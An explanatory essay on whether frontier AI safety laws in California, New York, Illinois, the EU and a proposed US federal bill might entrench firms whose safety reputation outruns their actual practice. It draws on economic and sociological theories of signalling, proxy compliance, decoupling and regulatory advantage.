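# Could AI safety regulation entrench firms whose reputation for safety exceeds their practice?

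## What is the worry, and which AI rules does it concern?

AI safety regulation requires companies to guard against serious harm from the AI systems they build. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted rules for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and members of the US Congress have proposed federal ones. Most of these rules require companies to demonstrate their caution to others, for example through a published safety policy, a report on a new model or an audit. Companies differ both in how cautious they are and in how well they demonstrate it. A rule that mostly measures the demonstration could give a lasting advantage to a company that is less cautious than it appears.

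Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have equally capable and equally dangerous models. Alder is famous for caution. It employs a large policy staff, publishes long risk reports and sends executives to testify before legislatures. Birch's engineers do much the same work as Alder's to stop their models from helping with a bioweapon or a break-in, but they write little of it down. A new law then requires both companies to publish a safety policy and pass a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Alder passes at once, but Birch needs a year to hire staff and write the documents. During that year, a hospital chain that buys only from audited suppliers signs a long contract with Alder. When one of Alder's models later causes an accident, its lawyers present the clean audit in court as evidence of reasonable care. Alder has gained a customer and some legal protection even though its models are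 no safer than Birch's.

Alder's *safety brand* is how careful customers, officials and the public believe it is. Its *safety practice* is what it does that changes the chance or size of harm from its systems. The two often go together, and a rule that rewards a deserved brand is fine. The clean audit is a *certification*, a formal statement by a regulator or third party that a firm or product meets a standard. Its value depends on the standard. The law in the example is a *process rule*, which requires documents, procedures or staff regardless of what harm follows. An *outcome-based test* measures how a system behaves or what harm it causes, regardless of the firm's procedures. For example, evaluators might spend a week trying to get each company's model to help with a nerve agent and count their successes. Alder and Birch would score the same on that test, and Alder's risk reports would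 not affect the result.

*Entrenchment* means a lasting market or political advantage that rivals cannot remove by offering a better or safer product. One good year for Alder doesn't meet that definition. If Birch passes its audit the following year and wins the hospital chain back, the law has cost Birch some money and had little other effect. Entrenchment is also different from *regulatory capture*, which is regulation that has come to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Alder may have lobbied for the audit because it knew it would pass, in which case capture would help explain its advantage. But the worry doesn't depend on bad motives, since legislators who had never met anyone from Alder could have written the same law in good faith because documents are easy to ask for.

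### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case that safety rules entrench the wrong firms needs all of the following:

1. Some firms' safety brand exceeds their safety practice.
2. The rules check what such firms are good at producing.
3. Passing the check brings an advantage that rivals cannot cheaply match.
4. The advantage survives once the gap between brand and practice is known.

The conclusion depends on all four conditions. If companies' reputations for safety match their practice, the reward goes to companies that deserve it. If the rules test how models behave, Alder's paperwork gives it no advantage. If Birch can get the same audit for the price of a few engineers, the audit adds to everyone's costs without giving any company an advantage. And if buyers and officials leave Alder once they learn that its models are no safer, the market has made a regrettable mistake but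 corrected it, so Alder isn't entrenched.

An argument that depends on four premises is easy to overrate. Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance and treated them as independent should give the conclusion only about a 24 percent chance. The premises are probably not independent, since a company that is good at building a brand may also be good at keeping it after bad news, and that would raise the figure. Still, a person can find every premise plausible and reasonably doubt the argument as a whole. A related worry, that safety rules might protect large firms just by being expensive to follow, needs only part of the argument. It concerns firms' size rather than their reputation, and could be true even if every reputation for safety were deserved.

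Three of the premises are about how companies, customers and officials behave. The evidence for the claim about what the rules check is mostly in the legal texts.

### Whom the rules cover

All five rules single out *frontier developers*, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each defines the class differently. The main criterion is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough proxy for the model's capabilities.

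| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training compute | Company size | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ | Main duties above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
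| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Above 10²⁶ | Main duties above $500 million | Civil penalty, with a separate ceiling for repeats |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Above 10²⁵ for the heavier duties | No minimum | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |
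| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill before the House | Above 10²⁶ | Higher tiers start at $50 million and $5 billion in revenue, with minimum AI spending | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and does not depend on revenue, so a company with modest revenue and one large model can fall under the heavier European duties and escape most of the American ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope. The penalties differ even more. For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the European maximum is $600 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is about $1 million. Because California's maximum is so low, a large developer there probably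 cares more about how compliance affects its reputation than about the fine.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, set the pattern. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a *safety framework*, a policy stating which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report such risks.

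New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, copies most of this and shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Few large developers could realistically stay out of all three, which is why Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the result "essentially a national framework".

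Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. DLA Piper (2026) called Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote that the auditor examines the developer's compliance, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini read the statute the same way. A developer can pass a compliance audit without the auditor having tried to make a model misbehave. A hospital chain that had heard the first description would take a passed audit as evidence about the model itself, and Alder's sales staff would have little reason to correct it. The audits do not begin until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*), so nobody yet knows how auditors or buyers will treat them.

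### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that it carries "systemic risk". Its provider must then also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The provider must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, but the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can order a provider to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market.

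In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out steps for meeting these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, send the AI Office a report on each model, and bring in outside evaluators unless certain exceptions apply. In return, they may use the code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show compliance some other way. Of the benefits in these five rules, this is the closest to the legal protection Alder had, although any company can get it by signing the chapter and keeping its promises.

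### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The legislative tracker LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry showed a referral to two House committees that day and no further action as of September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills House committees had cleared over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. Trahan then released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's name on it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged it the least prescriptive of three serious frontier bills before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

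The two versions differ on *preemption*, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same matter. The July bill would have barred states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

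The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. Any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and disclose critical incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also submit to continuing assessment. The June draft used only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text also counts spending, so it would treat a start-up that earned $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI as large, although the same start-up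 would escape the main duties in California, New York and Illinois.

Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That suits the sponsors' aim of covering only the "handful of companies" at the frontier, as Representative Scott Franklin put it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But if training methods improve, a model as dangerous as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today may take far fewer in two years, and officials could not lower the thresholds to cover it.

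The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. A third party reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to the relevant records, staff and systems, though it may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes. Federal officials would set minimum contents for frameworks.

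The assessment of very large developers is more ambitious. An "independent verification organization", a kind of *third-party evaluator* (an outside body that tests a company's models or checks its practices), must judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate. The bill defines them as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with greater anticipated benefits can carry more risk and still pass. Catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, when a model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes control.

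The bill would require an evaluator seeking a licence to show a new Under Secretary of Commerce that it is independent of the AI industry, and to submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. A licensed evaluator must report to the government and the developer simultaneously at least every six months, so that the developer cannot negotiate over a draft only it has seen. It must report within seven days if an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the evaluator loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or relies on obsolete methods. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models the evaluator verified turn out to fall short of the standard, unless the evaluator had spotted the fault and the developer ignored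 a fix that would have worked. Lawsuits are much less of a threat, because the bill makes evaluators immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

Supporters see this as the solution to empty paperwork. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill because evaluators would assess whether a company's framework, if properly followed, adequately reduces catastrophic risk. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, stressed that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field".

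They have a point, but the penalty clauses weaken it. A very large developer pays up to $1 million a day if it fails to hire an evaluator, refuses access, misses a deadline or misrepresents what it has done. No clause fines it for inadequate precautions. After a bad assessment, it must explain within 14 days what it has done or intends to do, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Officials could write regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which might narrow this gap. As the July text stands, the adequacy standard exposes the evaluator, which can lose its licence, to a harsher penalty than the company that built the model. The exception is that the Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer's paperwork is in order, and wilful defiance carries up to ten years in prison.

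Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That omission could help an undeserved advantage last, since employees are often the first to know that a company's safety practice has fallen behind its reputation.

AI companies may hire outside auditors before any American law requires them to. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 under an accord with the White House. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding. All six companies could therefore be advertising audits a year before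 Illinois first requires one, with no statute defining what an audit must cover.

### What the duties have in common

The next table sorts the duties by what a company must do to meet them. For the FRONTIER Act, it uses the July text.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | Framework; report on each new model | Framework; model report | Framework; model report | Public summary of training data; most other documents go to regulators or customers | Framework; model report; redacted audit and assessment reports |
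| Follow a procedure | Keep to own framework | Keep to own framework | Keep to own framework | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risk; secure the model | Keep to own framework, which must meet federal minimums |
| Report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Required | Required, without undue delay | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Undergo outside evaluation | None | None | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | AI Office may test models; code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yearly compliance audit; licensed evaluator for very large developers |
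| Achieve a result | None | None | None | Reduce systemic risk, to a level the company sets under the code | No fine for inadequate precautions; government may halt a model that poses imminent catastrophic risk |

The second premise is that the rules check what such firms are good at producing, and the bottom row provides most of the support for it. None of the three state laws requires a model to behave in a particular way or sets a limit on harm. A company with good lawyers and a good policy department can meet most of their requirements, and Alder excels in both areas. The risk is *proxy compliance*, which means fully meeting the visible requirement while reducing harm less than would be best for society.

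Two of the duties are harder to meet with paperwork alone than they look. A company that has promised in its framework not to release a model that fails a certain test must keep the promise or break the law, so the framework can become an outcome-based test. But the company largely decides how demanding that test is, and a company that makes vague promises may do better in a compliance audit than one that makes precise promises, because vague promises are easier to keep. Incident reports concern things that have actually gone wrong, which better policy documents can't undo. But a developer can report only the incidents it notices, so a company with excellent monitoring will report more than one that isn't looking, and may end up with the worse reputation.

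Process rules could still help, because having to write a plan, name the person responsible and test before release may well lead a careless company to find faults it would have missed. But the table shows that the state laws, on their own, would have trouble distinguishing Alder from a company whose models really were safer. The European rules are better placed to do so, because officials there can test a model themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would depend on how good the licensed evaluators were.

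Legislators could have chosen a different kind of rule. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Such a rule would fill the bottom row, and a company's skill with documents would matter much less.

The table supports only half of the second premise. It shows that the rules mostly check documents and procedures, but not that companies with inflated brands are better at producing them than their rivals are. Birch, for example, might write an excellent framework once a law gave it a reason to.

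## How could a safety rule reward signalling over risk reduction?

Birch, Alder and a company with dangerous models will each write a good framework if the certificate it earns is worth more than the framework costs to write. Whether a buyer can learn anything about safety from the certificate depends on how those costs differ between companies. Economists have had a theory about this since the 1970s.

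### What makes a certificate informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that employers who cannot see applicants' ability can infer it from their education, even if that education taught them nothing useful. In Spence's example, some applicants do work worth 1 and others do work worth 2, and each unit of education costs the less able applicants 1 and the abler ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An abler applicant who gets the education spends 0.75 and nets 1.25, more than the 1 he would earn without it. A less able applicant would spend 1.5 and net only 0.5, so he goes without. Employers find that the educated applicants are abler, so they hire the same way the next year.

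Education signals ability only because it is harder for less able people to get. Spence pointed out that if it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would get the same amount and employers would learn nothing. He added in a footnote that the difficulty of getting a signal can depend on one kind of ability and not another. This matters for safety certificates because a company may find the paperwork easy for reasons unrelated to how dangerous its models are.

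In a hypothetical example, a certificate is worth 100 to each of four companies, in extra sales and legal protection. Under one version of the law, a company earns the certificate by submitting a compliance file. Under another, it must pass a test of its models and fix whatever fails.

| Company | Cost of file | Net gain from file | Cost of test | Net gain from test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, large | 20 | +80 | 30 | +70 |
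| Careless, large | 25 | +75 | 130 | −30 |
| Careful, small | 120 | −20 | 60 | +40 |
| Careless, small | 125 | −25 | 140 | −40 |

If the certificate requires a company to submit a file, both large companies submit one and neither small company does, so a buyer who sees the certificate learns that the holder is large. If it requires a test instead, careless companies face much higher costs because they have more to repair. Only the careful companies take the test, so the buyer learns that the holder is careful, as the certificate was meant to show.

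Careful companies also pay slightly less for the file, since they have already done some of the work it describes. So among companies of the same size, the file meets Spence's condition. But the difference is tiny compared with the value of the certificate. The file would separate the two large companies only if the certificate were worth between 20 and 25, and even then the careful small company would not get one. The test sorts all four companies correctly if the certificate is worth anything between 60 and 130.

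If the certificate were worth 150, all four companies would want it under either law. The two careless companies could then get it with a file without changing anything, but with a test they would have to repair their failures first. A company that takes a good test purely for the money still has to reduce its risk, at least for the dangers the test covers.

In Spence's theory, employers correct their mistakes because they see how well each new hire works and adjust the wages they offer. A hospital chain that buys only from certified AI companies can do the same only if bad models cause accidents often enough for it to notice. And if the law attaches a benefit to the certificate, such as protection in court, the certificate keeps some of its value even when no buyer trusts it.

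Signalling can also be wasteful even when it works. If half of Spence's applicants are abler and nobody signals, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the abler applicants end up with 1.25 and the others with 1, so both groups are worse off. Safe AI companies could likewise spend more on proving their safety than the proof earns them.

### Why a company might stop at the required level

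A company that has decided to seek a certificate still has to choose how much safety work to do beyond what the certificate requires. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a model of that choice. A vendor sells an AI system to a deployer, which is a customer such as the hospital chain. A regulator stands behind them, with powers that the model fixes in advance. Events happen in this order:

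1. The vendor chooses its *auditability*, meaning how easily others can check the system, and its *mitigation*, meaning how far it reduces the chance of harm.
2. The deployer sees both choices. It adopts the system if auditability reaches a required floor, such as a procurement standard, and then decides how closely to monitor it.
3. Harm either happens or doesn't. If it does, and usable evidence exists, the vendor faces a penalty. Auditability and monitoring both make evidence more likely.

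With most of the constants set to 1, as in the worked example, the payoffs are:

- Vendor: B − t²/2 − e²/2 − (θ − e)(p + Δ)
- Deployer: V − I − m²/2 − (θ − e)(1 − p/(1 + s))

*t* is auditability, *e* is mitigation and *m* is monitoring, and each additional unit of any of them costs more than the last. *B* is what the vendor gains from adoption, *V* is what the system is worth to the deployer and *I* is the cost of installing it. The chance of harm is θ without mitigation, and mitigation reduces it to θ − *e*. The chance of evidence is *p* = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*). Δ is the extra exposure to penalties from independent audits, and the vendor cannot reduce this exposure by being hard to check. The switching cost, *s*, reflects how hard it is for the deployer to leave.

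The vendor stops exactly at the auditability floor, because it gets B there and gains nothing by going further. More auditability would cost more and produce more evidence against the vendor. The deployer would monitor a little less in response, but not by enough to cancel the extra evidence.

How much a vendor does to reduce harm depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for. It pays only when someone can prove the harm, even though society bears the full loss every time. In the case with the most lock-in, ordinary evidence turns up about a fifth of the time, so the vendor has far too little reason to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance.

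Lock-in indirectly makes this worse. The hospital chain can use evidence of faults to demand compensation or threaten to leave. If its staff have built years of work around Alder's model, the threat to leave isn't credible, so the chain has less reason to pay people to look for faults. Less monitoring produces less evidence, which lowers the penalty Alder expects, so Alder does less mitigation.

In the worked example, the unmitigated risk is 0.6 and the auditability floor is 0.2. The best level of mitigation for society is then 0.6, which would remove the harm entirely.

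| Case | Switching cost | Independent audit power | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Easier switching lowers expected harm by about 27 percent, but even a switching cost of zero in the same equations would lower it only to about 0.21. In the third case, the audit accounts for the whole reduction, although the reforms appear to complement each other. Burnat and Davidson calculate that an audit power of about 0.42 would eliminate the harm in this example whatever the switching cost. The deployer then stops monitoring because there is nothing left to detect.

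Burnat and Davidson propose four remedies. Independent audit rights raise Δ directly. Portability, such as compatible interfaces and data that customers can take with them, lowers the switching cost. Incident reporting and liability tied to actual harm raise what the vendor expects to pay without relying on evidence it controls. But a weak audit would do little, and Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the companies they audit may share an interest in looking rigorous. On their reading of the EU AI Act, company-controlled documents mostly add to auditability, while the AI Office's power to test models adds to independent audit power. By the same reasoning, an Illinois auditor who only compared a company's records with its framework would add little to Δ.

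The model's numbers, including 0.37, are illustrative, not estimates. Because the model has only one vendor, it can explain proxy compliance but not entrenchment, which requires a rival to shut out. The switching cost that weakens the hospital chain's threats would probably also stop it from moving to a safer rival, but Burnat and Davidson leave competition between vendors to later work. The vendor in the model also has no inflated reputation for safety. The deployer can see exactly how little mitigation the vendor has done, and adopts the system anyway because it meets the floor.

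### When procedures drift away from the work

Burnat and Davidson's vendor reaches the floor by calculation, but an organisation can also get there without anyone planning it, according to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). The paper distinguishes an organisation's formal structure, such as its departments, policies and procedures, from its daily work. Organisations adopt the structures that laws, professions and public opinion treat as proper, and they gain trust and money by doing so, whether or not the structures help. But general rules often suit particular jobs badly. Enforcing them strictly would disrupt the work or reveal the poor fit, so organisations let their daily work diverge from their formal structure, which sociologists call *decoupling*. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that concentrate on treating patients and try to ignore their cure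 rates.

In an AI company, decoupling might mean that a safety committee holds every meeting the company's framework requires, while engineers and executives decide release dates elsewhere. This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in such organisations often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and they took no position on whether decoupling makes organisations less effective overall. Alder's models might be very safe for reasons its framework never mentions, but an auditor who read the framework would have little idea whether they were.

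Decoupling should be more common where results are hard to judge, as they are with catastrophic risk. A careful company will go most years without a catastrophe, and a careless one probably will too. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper while differing widely in practice. If that happened with safety frameworks, a regulator could compare them and learn almost nothing about which company to worry about.

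Meyer and Rowan's theory also gives less reason for optimism about audits than the economic model, in which a calculating vendor does more mitigation when it faces a stronger audit. They expected organisations to minimise inspection and turn what remained into ceremony, with help from outsiders such as accrediting agencies, which tend to accept credentials at face value. If they are right, requiring another audit may only add another ceremony. That probably depends on whether the auditor examines models or paperwork, since a finding that a model explains how to make a nerve agent is hard to dismiss as a formality.

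There is some evidence of decoupling in AI work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products, covering 2019 to August 2025. Companies had increasingly adopted toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but practitioners still lacked training, support from their organisations and tools that suited their daily work. This is roughly what Meyer and Rowan would predict, but it is also what one would expect in a young field, because writing a guideline takes less time than training people to follow it. Of the studies, 106 used interviews, which are good at revealing what practitioners find difficult but cannot show how much harm their products cause. The review supports the claim that companies can adopt guidelines and documentation before their practice matches them, but it doesn't show that this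 gap is largest at the companies with the best reputations.

### How a costly rule can help the companies it regulates

Besides the rewards from buyers and courts, a company can profit from a rule because its competitors find the rule more expensive. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss in the hope of driving others out. Raising rivals' costs does not require selling at a loss, and it can be profitable immediately even if the rivals survive. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out competitors and costs the dominant company almost nothing.

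The dominant company gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose Alder sells 100 contracts for 10 each at a cost of 8 each, making a profit of 200. A new rule adds 0.5 to Alder's cost per contract and 2 to its rivals', and the market price rises to 11. If Alder keeps its 100 contracts, its profit rises to 250, so it would have good reason to support the rule even if the rule made nobody safer.

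This example treats compliance as a cost per contract, which is often wrong for AI safety rules. A framework costs about the same to write whether a company has ten customers or ten thousand. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) showed that such fixed costs don't change the price in a competitive market, because the price depends on what it costs to supply one more unit. A paperwork rule would therefore do little to raise prices while Alder's existing rivals stayed in business. But a company will enter the market only if it expects to cover all its costs, including the fixed ones. So a compliance file is more likely to protect Alder by discouraging newcomers, or by pushing out a rival that was barely surviving, than by letting Alder charge more straight away. A duty to monitor every conversation with a model would work more like the numerical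 example, because its cost grows with use.

Even then, Alder needs customers who can't easily switch to products the rule doesn't cover, because otherwise the price won't rise much. The revenue thresholds in the state laws also limit how much those laws can burden a small entrant directly.

The theory supports the third premise, that passing the check brings an advantage rivals cannot cheaply match, but not the first, because it applies equally to a company that deserves its reputation for safety. A profit for Alder also doesn't prove that the rule is bad. Salop and colleagues noted that a regulation can both help consumers and enrich a group of producers, and that there was little decisive evidence that the pursuit of such profits alone explained laws in areas such as drug safety and pollution. They thought their analysis could at least rule out that explanation when a regulation's supporters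 could not plausibly have profited from raising rivals' costs.

The two motives often work together. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the classic example. Baptists campaign to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support the same law because it removes their legal competition for a day. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had at first believed that regulators chose expensive rules by mistake. He came to think they chose them because simple, uniform rules are easier to enforce and leave officials fewer decisions to get wrong. One of his examples is a requirement that petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a single target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for less money.

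A requirement to publish a safety framework is attractive for the same reason. An official can quickly confirm that a company has published one, while judging whether its precautions are adequate takes expertise and risks a lawsuit. Safety campaigners, large companies and regulators could all be content with a process rule, for different reasons.

In Yandle's account, the bootleggers who profit from a rule and the Baptists who support it on moral grounds are different people. A company with a strong safety brand could be both at once, and legislators would have trouble telling which motive was behind its lobbying, because a sincere company and a self-interested one might ask for the same law. Yandle also expected such rules to last, since each results from a hard political fight and the winners will defend it. However, he thought the arrangement could be upset by new technology and new information,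 and AI produces a lot of both.

### A brand as something to lose

All of these theories make a reputation for safety look suspicious, but another respectable theory treats an expensive brand as a reason to trust a company. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagined a market with no courts or regulators to enforce promises. Customers cannot judge quality before they buy, but they know which company they bought from. If a company cheats one customer, all of them hear about it by the next purchase and never buy its high-quality product again.

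Even this is not enough to keep a company honest if competition has pushed the price down to cost. A company that makes no profit on future sales loses nothing when its customers leave, so the threat of losing them doesn't deter it from cheating. Customers must therefore pay a premium over cost, and the future premiums must be worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. With an interest rate of 5 percent, a company that earns 10 a year honestly would turn down a year of cheating that earned it less than 210.

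Such premiums attract competitors. In Klein and Leffler's account, each company competes by spending money on things that would be worthless if the company lost its customers' trust, such as advertising, logos and luxurious shops. The spending works like a bond that the company forfeits if it cheats, so customers who can see the spending have some reason to believe the company's promises.

Under the signalling theory, Alder's policy staff and long risk reports may be wasted money or a way to buy a certificate, while under the bond theory they are part of what Alder would lose if customers discovered that it had cut corners. Both theories predict lavish spending on a safety brand, so that spending by itself is poor evidence of entrenchment. A new company could post its own bond, but it would have to find the money first, and it might have to do so even if its models were as safe as Alder's.

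Spence limited his theory to people, such as job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier developers fall outside that limit because there are few of them and they sell to the same customers year after year. In that respect they are closer to the companies Klein and Leffler describe.

A more recent paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the provider's reputation. In its model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each business over the access fee. The businesses then decide how much to spend on further safety training, and finally compete for consumers. If a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about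 a cancelled booking, the travel agency bears the full cost. The provider still has a reason to prevent accidents, because a safer model saves the agencies money and so it can charge them more for access.

Competition strengthens the agencies' incentive to invest in safety, since a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from the others. Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it has to share the gains with the agencies when they bargain. A legal minimum for safety raises investment if it is above what the companies would have chosen, but if it is too strict, the provider may leave the market. The model assumes that officials can enforce the minimum perfectly.

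Both 2026 models have a single company selling AI to business customers, but Burnat and Davidson's leads to proxy compliance and Tsoy's to real investment in safety, mainly because of what customers pay for. Burnat and Davidson's vendor gets the same benefit from every adoption as long as it meets the safety floor, so extra safety never earns it a higher price. Tsoy's provider can charge for safety because its customers know what accidents will cost them. If those customers could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one, they would have no reason to pay more for the safe one, and the provider would lose its incentive to invest in safety. Neither model addresses entrenchment, because each has only one provider.

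Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risk, the main concern of the frontier AI laws. It covers only lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more safety training. Its main welfare measure also omits direct harm to consumers, so the investment level that is best for the market in this model could still be too low for the public.

### How soon and how surely customers see harm

Whether a brand works as a bond depends heavily on how quickly customers discover cheating. Suppose an honest Alder earns 10 a year and discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, so its business is worth 100. By skipping safety work, it could earn 15 a year until customers found out and left. If the chance of discovery in any year is *d*, the dishonest business is worth 15/(0.10 + *d*). Honesty is more profitable if *d* is above 5 percent, because the dishonest business is then worth less than 100.

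Ordinary faults easily meet that threshold, since customers of a chatbot that gives bad advice will complain within weeks. But if the skipped work would cause a visible disaster only about once in fifty years, the chance of discovery is about 2 percent a year, and Alder does better by cheating. Lock-in raises the threshold. If customers find it so hard to leave that Alder would go on earning 7.5 a year after they found out, the chance of discovery has to exceed 20 percent a year to keep Alder honest. Even then, an outside test with a 25 percent chance of catching the omission each year would be enough, provided customers believed the result. So a good test can give a firm reason to protect its reputation when the risk of being exposed by an accident would not.

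Klein and Leffler identified other ways for the bond to fail. If customers forget or don't share what they know, companies need a larger premium to stay honest. If customers can't tell which company supplied a bad product, one company's cheating harms the whole industry. And if everyone knows when a company will make its last sale, no premium can keep it honest in that final period, because it has no later sales to lose. An AI company close to bankruptcy, or one that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals, might care just as little about its future reputation.

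Customers may also have less reason to punish a firm when the harm falls on other people. In Klein and Leffler's market, the cheated customer stops buying, and in Tsoy's, the agency that suffers the accident bargains over the fee. If a stranger uses Alder's model to help make a weapon, the victims are probably not Alder's customers. The hospital chain may be horrified, but its own service works as well as before.

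| Harm | When customers are likely to learn of it | Who bears most of the loss | Theory that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong advice about bookings | Within days or weeks | The business that uses it | Market incentives and the brand as a bond |
| A weakness in the model exposes hospital records | Within months, if anyone traces it | The hospital and its patients | Either one, depending on tracing and lock-in |
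| The model helps someone make a weapon | Perhaps only after a disaster | The public | Signalling and proxy compliance |

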